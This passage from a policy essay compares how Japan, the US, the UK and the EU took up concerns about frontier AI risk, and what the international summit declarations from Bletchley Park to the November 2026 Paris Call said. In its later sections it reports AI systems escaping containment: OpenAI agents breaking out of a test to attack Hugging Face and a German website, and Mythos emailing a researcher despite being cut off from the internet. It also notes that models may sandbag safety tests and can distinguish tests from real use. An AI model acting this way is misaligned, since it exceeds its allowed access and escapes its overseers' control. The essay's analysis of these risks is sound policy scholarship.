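The timetable suggests a smaller role for Mythos. On 19 December, before the Cabinet formally adopted the first plan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had asked for a fuller one by the summer of 2026. On 18 February, seven weeks before Anthropic released the model, a working group began to discuss strengthening the institute, according to a Cabinet Office discussion paper from April. Mythos therefore can't explain why ministers revised the plan or wanted a larger institute, but it helps explain why cyberattacks, which took up half a sentence in the first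 plan's list of risks, became the main security concern of the second.

*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) directs the institute to write safety guidelines for AI agents, evaluate the most capable models to help prevent threats to national security, collect and share information on vulnerabilities and incidents, and help set international standards. The government is to recruit more technical experts for the institute. The plan also calls for a mechanism to connect the institute's results with rules and guidelines, so that worrying test results lead to some official response.

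They did not promise that the institute would receive foreign models before release. The text mentions "further cooperation" with foreign agencies and AI developers, but no agreement with a named company and no deadline for access. The British institute had such agreements and still lost access for 17 days that September, after a request from the White House. Japan depends on the same American companies and, like Britain, has no law that could compel them to give access.

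Ministers wrote that, because of the risks from highly capable models, the government should review its rules "proactively and continuously", including the AI Act itself. This was a marked change from the earlier confidence in existing law, but it committed ministers only to considering changes. For now, they kept to alerts, inspections of government systems and the use of AI to find and repair vulnerabilities.

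The speed that makes guidance attractive also drew complaints. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) reports that the government published the draft of the second plan on 19 June. Four days later the Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, protested that companies had been given less than a week to comment. It asked for about a month and pointed out that it had made the same complaint about the Guideline in December. Because the government depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, they might reasonably expect it to consult them.

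### What the Japanese texts call the danger

The English versions of these plans are provisional translations, and the Japanese is sometimes plainer. The second plan's English text repeatedly refers to "highly capable frontier AI". In the Japanese draft that officials put before the Strategic Headquarters, the corresponding term is usually 高性能AI, or "high-performance AI". Either the translators or someone editing the final text added "frontier", which British ministers and the AI companies had made a policy term. Readers who rely on the English could overestimate how far Japanese officials had adopted the term.

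The Japanese draft does not use the terms loss of control, extinction or AGI. It does use the term 制御機能, "control functions", which officials wanted developers to build into their models and which also appears in a paragraph about disinformation. A control function could be a way to shut down a system that resists correction, but it could equally be a filter on what a chatbot writes. The 2017 guidelines were more explicit, naming loss of control and including a principle on controllability. Controllability is not among the ten "main elements" of the 2025 Guideline.

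The draft is more ambiguous about cyberattacks. One passage describes an agent that finds vulnerabilities, then plans, carries out and corrects an attack "autonomously" (自律的に), without specifying whether a person ordered it. In the list of measures, however, officials mostly wrote of attacks that involve the malicious use (悪用) of AI. An agent that attacks another company without instructions, as OpenAI's agents did that summer, fits the first description but not the second. Officials also warned of large-scale failures from "chains of malfunctions" (不具合の連鎖), a kind of accident that can happen without any system having goals of its own.

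Japanese officials treated recursive self-improvement as progress. In a passage on how quickly AI had advanced, their plan said that "AI creating AI" (AIがAIを創る) had become possible because AI could now write code. The plan concluded from this that Japan must get better at using AI, whereas von der Leyen and Burnham cited the same development that autumn as a reason for alarm.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, spoke at a hearing held by Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a summary of its proposals that April, quotes him as saying that AI's recent progress was only the prologue to a tremendous transformation of human society. The party concluded that Japan should redesign its industry, government and security around AI, a conclusion it could reach without sharing Legg's concern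 about extinction.

### Japan's place on the scale

Japan's position depends on the risk, so a single placement would be misleading. For each risk, the table shows the highest step that Japan's official texts support as of the July 2026 plan.

| Risk | Basis for the placement | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No mention in the plans or the Guideline | None |
| Loss of control | Self-replicating models in the G7 code, to which the Guideline refers companies | 3, stated reason |
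| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The G7 code; terrorism that uses AI in the July 2026 plan | 3, stated reason |
| Severe cyberattacks | The institute's task of evaluating what models can do | 4, dedicated body |

Japan's placement for loss of control depends almost entirely on the G7 code. Without it, the recent Japanese texts would hardly reach the second step, since "unintended operations" could mean any software fault. Ministers did choose to refer companies to the code, and a company that follows it will look for self-replication, so Japan has taken up the concern, though only indirectly. Frazier's judgement in May 2024 that Japan had expressed the AI safety community's concerns "to a lesser extent" was therefore fair, and the national plans since then have moved further from loss of control.

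The fourth step is secure for cyberattacks only if they count as a long-term risk. Much of the July plan responds to abilities that Mythos already had, and an attack on a bank need not be a catastrophe. But ministers also asked the institute to evaluate highly capable models before they threaten national security, which implies preparing for systems more dangerous than those already in use. On weapons, ministers made the police and other agencies responsible for responding to terrorism. The institute may test for dangers from weapons as part of its security work, but the plan does not specifically assign it that task.

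## What the four governments agreed with one another

Between 2023 and 2026 the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and Japan negotiated texts on advanced AI at summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Two more texts were open to them in autumn 2026: an appeal by the leaders of Finland and Norway, and a declaration from a meeting that France hosted on 9 November. None of these texts is legally binding, but they are useful for comparing the four, because negotiators have to remove whatever the most reluctant signatory won't accept. Some of the other signatories may have been willing to go much further.

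| Text | Date | US | UK | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 21 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
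| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | No | No | Yes | Not reported |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | No | Unclear | No | No |

### Bletchley Park

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and all 28 countries present, including China, signed its declaration, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) stated that the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. It named two main sources of risk: deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

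The second phrase also appears in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which EU legislators were finishing at the time of the summit.

The declaration does not mention extinction, AGI or a date. Like the one-sentence statement on extinction that May, it was vague enough for people with quite different fears to sign, which probably helped to get both China and the United States to agree to it.

The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies based on it. They accepted that their approaches might differ, which left each of the four governments free to regulate, or not, as it had already planned. They wrote that developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged those companies to be open about their plans for preventing "misuse and issues of control". They also agreed to meet again in 2024.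 All four governments had now cited the danger as a reason for joint research, the third step on the scale of uptake.

On the second day, a smaller group of ministers from the four governments and a few others, without China, went further and agreed with leading companies that states should help test new models before and after release. The summit also asked Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

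### Seoul and the thresholds that never came

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration, which set innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. On the second day, 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a Ministerial Statement. It contains the most specific language on loss of control that all four governments have signed.

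The ministers wrote that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples included deception, getting round safeguards, and self-replication without human permission. A model that could copy itself to another company's servers but never tries to has the capability but not the propensity. Thorstad's objection to the argument for existential risk concerns propensity, since he doubts that capable agents would generally seek power. The ministers did not have to settle whether they would, because they said only that either capability or propensity could pose a severe risk.

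The governments also agreed to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and to aim to have proposals ready before the summit in France the following February. Shared thresholds would have set the same limit on risk for every developer, whichever country it worked in. The French summit's statement contained none.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

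On 21 May, sixteen companies made their own promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. None of the sixteen was Japanese, and four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit, setting out which dangerous capabilities it would test for and what it would do if it found them.

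Suppose a developer worries that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer first writes down how much help would be too much, for instance enough to get someone with a basic science degree past the steps where amateurs usually fail. It then picks tests that could detect this ability and repeats them as its models improve. It also decides in advance which safeguards a model with this ability would need, such as filters on dangerous questions and better protection of the weights against theft. If a model reaches the limit, the developer must put those safeguards in place before release. If it can't, the Seoul commitments require it "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

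This method lets people agree on a response without agreeing on when the danger will come, or whether it will. A sceptic who expects no model to be of much use to bioterrorists for decades loses little by promising to add safeguards if one is. Anthropic applied the method in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because tests could no longer rule out that the model crossed the company's limit on weapons, though they had not shown that it did.

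Loss of control is harder to handle in this way. Filtering users' questions does not help when the danger comes from the model itself, and a model that can deceive its overseers may also deliberately do badly on the test meant to catch it. A framework can include close monitoring and tight limits on what a model can access, but there is less reason to be confident that these would work on a much more capable system.

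Each company also sets its own limits, as it does under California's law and the EU's Code. The commitments advise it to consult "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, but no one can veto a limit that is too generous or stop the company from raising it later. By 2025 the research group METR had counted twelve companies with published policies of this kind.

### The network of institutes

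At Seoul the leaders of the four also signed a statement of intent to connect their AI safety institutes in a network. The United States chaired the network's first meeting, held in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump's election. The founding members were the four governments plus Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The AI Office represented the EU.

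Its members mostly work on making their tests comparable. In their first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the largest version of Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts, and on its performance in several languages. They didn't test for catastrophic risks. They wanted to find out how much small differences in method changed the results, because two governments can't rely on each other's tests if one rates a model safe and the other rates it dangerous only because they phrased the questions differently. A later exercise tested AI agents for risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks.

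In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The United Kingdom took over as the network's coordinator.

The network has no authority over companies or over its own members. Shared methods are of little use to a tester that lacks access to a model, and members have no obligation under the arrangement to help one another get access, as the British institute found in September 2026.

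### The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

Bengio's team published an interim report for the Seoul summit, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The reports make no policy recommendations, which is one reason governments as different as China's and the United Kingdom's could support them. Japan and the EU backed both full editions. The United States backed the first but declined to back the second.

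Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 edition that people would lose control of an AI system only if three conditions were met. The system would need certain abilities, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking attempts to stop it. It would have to use them against its overseers' wishes. And somebody would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so, for example with internet access and little supervision. They judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities but did not have enough of them to cause a loss of control.

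The breakdown is useful for policy because it gives officials three places to intervene. They can address the setting even if nobody knows how to measure a model's intentions. The breakdown also makes the uncertainty clearer, since current tests measure the second condition worst. The report noted that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

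The judgement about existing systems is from February 2026. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. OpenAI contained them, so this was not loss of control in the report's strict sense, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control. But the agents showed in practice some of the evasion that the report had described mainly from laboratory experiments.

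### Paris, February 2025: two refusals for different reasons

The French government renamed the third gathering the AI Action Summit and invited far more participants. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* contrasts the summit with the tight focus on safety at Bletchley Park and Seoul, and compares what President Emmanuel Macron had in mind to the annual UN climate conferences. At the summit, von der Leyen announced an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for European AI, according to *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025).

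The EU and Japan signed the closing statement, as did China (CNW, 2025). The statement is mostly about access to AI, sustainability and jobs. Its signatories praised the work of the two earlier summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments. The only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity", and they did not mention loss of control or catastrophe.

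The British government complained that the text did too little. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that a spokesperson said it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. A minister denied that Britain was siding with the United States. The government's stated reason fits its decision that same week to put "security" in the name of its institute, although ministers were also eager to attract AI investment, and refusing to sign did not hurt their relations with the US government.

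The American government gave no formal reason on the day. In his speech, Vice President JD Vance attacked Europe's "excessive regulation", and Jackson also connects the refusal with the text's commitment to "inclusive" AI and with China's signature. Vance thus objected to more governance, while the British wanted a clearer account of it. The statement they rejected contained very little about safety, so it would be a mistake to count the two refusals as a retreat from safety.

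On the last day of that summit Japan also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the other three had signed in September 2024. It is the only treaty on AI that all four have signed. It is binding, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than long-term risk. The parties must consider whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but only where those uses conflict with these values.

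### New Delhi, February 2026

The Indian government called its summit the AI Impact Summit. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations backed its declaration, this time including the United States. Business Standard lists the declaration's seven themes, which include skills, energy efficiency, the use of AI in science and wider access to computing resources.

The passage on security made the text easy for the American government to accept. Signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", alongside technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. They added that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", which commits them only to further study. They also proposed a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that countries could choose to adapt.

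The four governments' joint wording went from "catastrophic" harm to "potential security aspects" in a little over two years. The change shows what they could agree on together rather than each government's own opinion. By then, the EU's binding rules on systemic risk were already in force, and the British institute was still testing models for self-replication.

### The Call for Control of September 2026

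The subject came up again after the summer's escapes. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that AI "must remain under human guidance, supervision, and control" (quoted in News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Støre compared the international body they proposed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

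The leaders asked developers for compulsory testing before deployment and for independent evaluations. Governments were to agree common standards and share reports of serious incidents. The leaders also wanted UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed unspecified capability thresholds.

Von der Leyen was one of the 22 leaders who signed. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and France did not, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Most of the signatories therefore lead countries that do not build the most capable models, and the controls they asked for would fall mainly on companies elsewhere. They gave up little by signing, but that doesn't make the request unreasonable, because an escaped model could harm their countries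 too.

The next step involved all four governments. Akinai (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* that the G7's digital ministers discussed AI security online on 20 October, and that their chair issued a statement on frontier AI that included a high-level expert group as an option. A chair's statement does not need every participant's signature, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than the texts from Bletchley Park or Seoul.

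### The Paris meeting of 9 November 2026

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, on the eve of the Paris Peace Forum. Participants included Andy Burnham, Sanae Takaichi, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). That evening the Élysée published the outcome, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

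The text is much more direct than the ones from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi. Signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a focus on misuse and on "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They agreed to publish their test results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. They also promised to share information on serious incidents and give whistleblowers a confidential channel. Policymakers recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

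The developers promised to build mechanisms to shut their models down, "including during training and internal use", which would cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The promise is limited to operations within the company's control, since a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people are running. The developers also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", altering an open model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

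Ten companies signed the declaration, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Tokyo's Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

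### Who signed the Paris Call

Official versions of the Paris declaration on AI safety and security list different states. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. None of the four governments is among them, though three of the six states are EU members. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

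The Dutch list is wrong about Japan, or at least contradicts Japan's own government. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, told reporters on 10 November that Japan was considering its response in light of international discussions and should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan had decided not to join the document. The Dutch list also leaves out Sakana AI, so whoever compiled it may have confused the company with the country.

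It is harder to establish whether Britain signed. The Canadians said that the declaration remained open and that they were updating their list, so Burnham could have signed late. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that he joined the call and thanked Macron, but does not mention a signature. His office released that account before France or Canada published the declaration, so the omission is only weak evidence that he did not sign. Stanciuc still counted six states on the evening of 10 November. The Dutch list is unreliable about Japan, so it is not enough to establish that Britain signed, and three weeks later Burnham was promoting his own Manchester Compact.

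Bessent took part for the United States, but his government did not sign, and neither did China's.

### What Takaichi said and did not sign

Takaichi told the meeting that cyberattacks and "loss of control" (制御の喪失) were new challenges to national security, and that international cooperation was essential because the effects cross borders. Her statement was much plainer than her government's July plan, whose Japanese draft did not use the term "loss of control". She offered closer cooperation on assessing risks and sharing information, with help from the Japan AI Safety Institute. She also said that Japan was reviewing its AI Act and wanted to host an AI summit soon.

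Takaichi's remarks suggest that oversight may have been what Japan found difficult. She said she shared the goal of making frontier AI safe, but that there were various ways to reach it, "including how oversight is arranged" (監督の在り方も含め). The Paris Call commits its signatories to strict compliance with safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent evaluation by third parties. Japan's AI Act has no penalties and no such supervisory authority. Signing would have committed Takaichi to a position on oversight before her government had finished reviewing the law, which fits the reason Kihara gave.

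Short notice may also have been a reason Japan did not sign. The news agency Jiji reports that the French had announced the meeting only late in the previous week. Kihara mentioned this when he explained why Takaichi attended, but did not give it as a reason for not signing. The text lists the Hiroshima Process first among the efforts it builds on, so it was not opposed to Japan's own approach.

The companies and governments that signed did not agree on a common limit on risk, as Stanciuc points out, so Japan's signature would not have produced one. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for such limits ready by February 2025.

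## How the concern reached governments: argument, funding, events or state interest

Frazier wrote that the concerns officials voiced had originated with the AI safety community. The public record shows what those officials said and did, but it is weak evidence of their reasons. Observers have offered four main explanations: experts persuaded officials, donors paid to put sympathetic people near them, alarming events forced them to address the subject, or governments found that AI safety served interests they already had. More than one can be true. A good explanation must also account for why official interest rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and rose again in 2026.

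### Experts and their arguments

When politicians began looking for advice on advanced AI, the AI safety community was ready to give it. At Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang studied this community and called it an "AI safety epistemic community", meaning that it has clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Its members agree that AI is dangerous and largely agree on what counts as a good reason for thinking so.

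Ahmed and colleagues looked at four kinds of activity through which the community grows and develops its ideas:

- web forums and career advice, which bring in newcomers and direct them to jobs
- forecasts of AI progress
- research on AI safety
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical recruit as a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job building language models. Over time such people spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. This helps explain why officials who wanted experts in 2023 so often met people with these views. But Ahmed and colleagues studied the community, not the officials, so their work can't show that the advice changed anybody's mind.

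Some officials said that the arguments affected them. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially through biological weapons. Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests that he was already frightened before the hearing.

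The arguments were much older than the response, which weakens this explanation. Bostrom published his book in 2014, and the White House considered the possibility of an intelligence explosion in 2016 and decided that it should barely affect policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said in 2023 that think tanks had petitioned the British government about existential risks for years. He doubted that they had become better at it and thought instead that the world had got worse.

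Many officials lost interest in 2025, although the arguments had hardly changed. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China from 2015 to 2024, Kalish (2025) finds that the community had many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to gain lasting influence in either country. He attributes this failure to competition between great powers. In the United States, the Biden administration's openness to safety rules gave way to political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a renewed focus on AI's strategic uses. The Chinese state supported principles of AI ethics and gave experts a role in its institutions, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

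Two very different political systems sidelined the same kind of expert, but Kalish's case studies end in 2024. Members of Congress and even the White House returned to the subject in 2026, although the rivalry with China was as intense as ever. Competition can therefore limit experts' influence without ending it for good.

### Money, fellowships and advisers

In 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation centred on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology experts, called fellows, while they work in government offices and think tanks. A 1970 law allows this. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows.

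By the autumn of 2023 more than a dozen Horizon fellows were at work. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who worked most closely with Schumer on AI, each had one. Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the Defense, Homeland Security and State Departments and for two congressional committees.

Open Philanthropy also paid for research at think tanks that advise Congress. RAND received more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $97 million in two grants. That April, Alstott circulated a proposal to license advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Senators heard a case argued on its merits, but the expert making it worked for an organization with a large grant to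 study the subject, so it is hard to separate the influence of the money from that of the argument.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors.

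The people and offices concerned disputed much of this:

- **Horizon.** Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices.
- **Open Philanthropy.** Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He rejected the idea of a financial motive and argued that rules for frontier models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic most.
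- **RAND.** Its spokesperson said that no funder could influence its analysis.
- **The senators.** Blumenthal's office said that he made his own decisions, and Heinrich's that senior staff supervised the fellow. Young's said that his fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Rounds's office did not reply.

A document from August 2022 complicates Zwetsloot's answer. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

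Even if every denial is accurate, the fellows may have influenced legislation. Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had too few staff who understood technology. If a fellow is the only person in an office who can explain what a model does, she can shape a bill without being told what to put in it. But if Horizon had not existed, the same shortage might have led offices to rely on someone else for explanations, perhaps a company lobbyist.

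The same investigation said that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI. Those efforts did have links to the movement. Ian Hogarth, who led Sunak's taskforce, had invested in Anthropic and in the AI safety company Conjecture. Three of the four partner organisations the taskforce announced in September 2023 had received money from donors in the movement. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the Bletchley Park summit, encouraged people at an effective altruism conference to join the government, but warned them that apocalyptic talk seldom persuaded policymakers. The government denied that the movement had shaped its AI policy and said that Clifford was not part of the movement's core.

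These ties did not determine what advisers said. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, advised British officials before the summit. She told TIME that extreme risks were getting so much attention that she was "almost worrying that that's gone too far". She encouraged officials to consult experts on AI ethics as well.

Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Open Philanthropy had given the field a total of $330 million by 2023, a large sum for its size. They also report that major funders rapidly increased their spending on policy after ChatGPT and the public letters had caught politicians' attention. Some of the money therefore came too late to have caused official interest.

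Campos and Schiff explain why even the donors struggle to tell what their grants achieve. If a researcher receives a grant to work on a question that ten other teams are also pursuing, her effect is only the difference between what happens and what the other teams would have found without her. Similarly, an adviser's effect on a senator is the difference between the bills she writes and those she would have written with another adviser, and nobody can observe that difference directly.

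Money was still available in 2025, but the White House continued to deregulate. *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Anthropic's lobbying spending grew roughly sixfold during Trump's second term, to $1.1 million a month by late 2025. The company also gave $20 million to a political group that wants stricter oversight of AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of causing a "state regulatory frenzy". Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, so the money may have had more effect in the states than in Washington. Much richer companies were also lobbying on the other side.

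### ChatGPT, Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) cites a poll showing that 58 percent of American adults had heard of it within four months. Officials could now try a capable AI system instead of having to imagine one. According to Campos and Schiff, the two public letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, which he connected with his fears about AI, kept the subject in the news for months. This fits the change in the British government's attitude that spring.

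ChatGPT led some politicians to conclude that AI needed control, but it also made governments and companies afraid of missing out, and other politicians decided that their country needed an AI industry. Kraus's main example is France, whose government turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in the autumn of 2023, a few months after Mistral had raised €105 million. Trump's return can't explain this reversal, which came a year before his election.

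Claude Mythos Preview had a more specific effect. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the model too good at hacking to release generally and set up a $100 million programme to help selected organisations strengthen their defences. Within weeks, the White House was considering a government review of new models. The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot* quotes the journalist Tina Nguyen, who gave three reasons: Mythos had "spooked the national security apparatus", other countries were writing their own rules, and Sacks had lost his post in March. Her explanation combines several causes, only one of which is an event in the sense used here.

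Mythos prompted a US executive order on AI safety, but the technology industry had a good deal of influence over its terms, which suggests that a frightening model does not settle policy on its own. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) describes the draft that Trump postponed in May after the industry objected. The draft was already voluntary, and Lee concluded on 29 May that the administration's permissive attitude had won. The version that Trump signed four days later cut the period for sharing a model with the government before release from 90 days to 30.

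Mythos mainly raised the fear that people would misuse a model. The break-in at Hugging Face that July was closer to the AI safety community's central concern. OpenAI was testing two of its most capable models in a closed environment and had removed their usual safeguards to see what the models could do. They got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack another company.

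Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which evaluates AI models, says in Japan Today's *Has AI become too powerful to control?* that the models "understood" that OpenAI did not want them to carry out the break-in and did it anyway. It is hard to establish what a model understands, but the break-in is important regardless, because OpenAI had tried and failed to contain the models. There were other cases, including one in April in which Mythos, which was supposed to be cut off from the internet, had emailed a safety researcher at Anthropic. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University still defended testing with fewer safeguards as a way to learn about future abilities, but he wanted companies to treat such tests like work on dangerous viruses.

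Politicians responded quickly. A bill published on 23 July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In November the founders of the House caucus on AI safety gave the break-in as a reason for creating it and warned of "loss of control over advanced systems". Seven of the 26 founders were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Because the founders named the break-in themselves, their statement is better evidence of its influence than timing alone. But politicians may cite an incident because voters have heard of it, even when something else persuaded them.

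But incidents didn't reliably produce action. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) notes that the Senate was in recess until mid-September. During the recess, news emerged that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May and that the company had known for weeks. When senators started negotiating a bipartisan bill, people familiar with the talks said its main motivation was the resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) names Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune as the negotiators. If the account is right, an expert's warning moved them more than the attack had. By December they had passed nothing, and *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) still described an uphill battle against Trump's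 resistance.

### Standing, rivalry and cyber defence

Governments also had their own reasons to take an interest. Britain left the EU in 2020, so it had no vote on the AI Act. An international summit gave it a leading role in a field where most of the companies were American and the most ambitious law was European. In June 2023 Sunak said that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. The desire for a leading role explains why he would hold a summit better than it explains his choice of subject, since he could have sought such a role in medical AI or data protection without having to talk about extinction.

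In the United States, the obvious interest is staying ahead of China, which is compatible with both Biden's safety policies and the retreat of 2025. Biden expanded export controls on chips while also requiring safety reports from American developers and discussing AI with President Xi Jinping. Kraus describes how the pressure to compete grew before the retreat. In late 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI more capable than people at every task. In January 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek set off record losses in the value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

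Cyber defence fits the events of 2026 more closely. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that it was the concern behind the June restrictions on Anthropic's models. Officials eased the restrictions first for "trusted" American firms, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). A model that can find flaws is as useful to the owner of a network as to an attacker, so a government has good reason to want friendly organisations to have it.

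Officials also wanted control over AI for its own sake. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on safety. In February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same law to get Anthropic's technology without its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a presidential memorandum from that June requiring that no company be able to switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to cut off allied governments that were already using Mythos to protect critical systems.

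It is hard to explain American policy by state interest, because the interest stayed the same while the policy reversed. American officials wanted secure networks in both January 2025 and June 2026. Yet Trump began his term by revoking the duty to report test results, including results on hacking. Hendrix points out that Biden's officials had designed this duty to reveal the kind of risk that Trump's officials later reacted to. Officials need either persuasion or experience to form a view of what serves their country's interests.

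### Comparing the explanations with the dates

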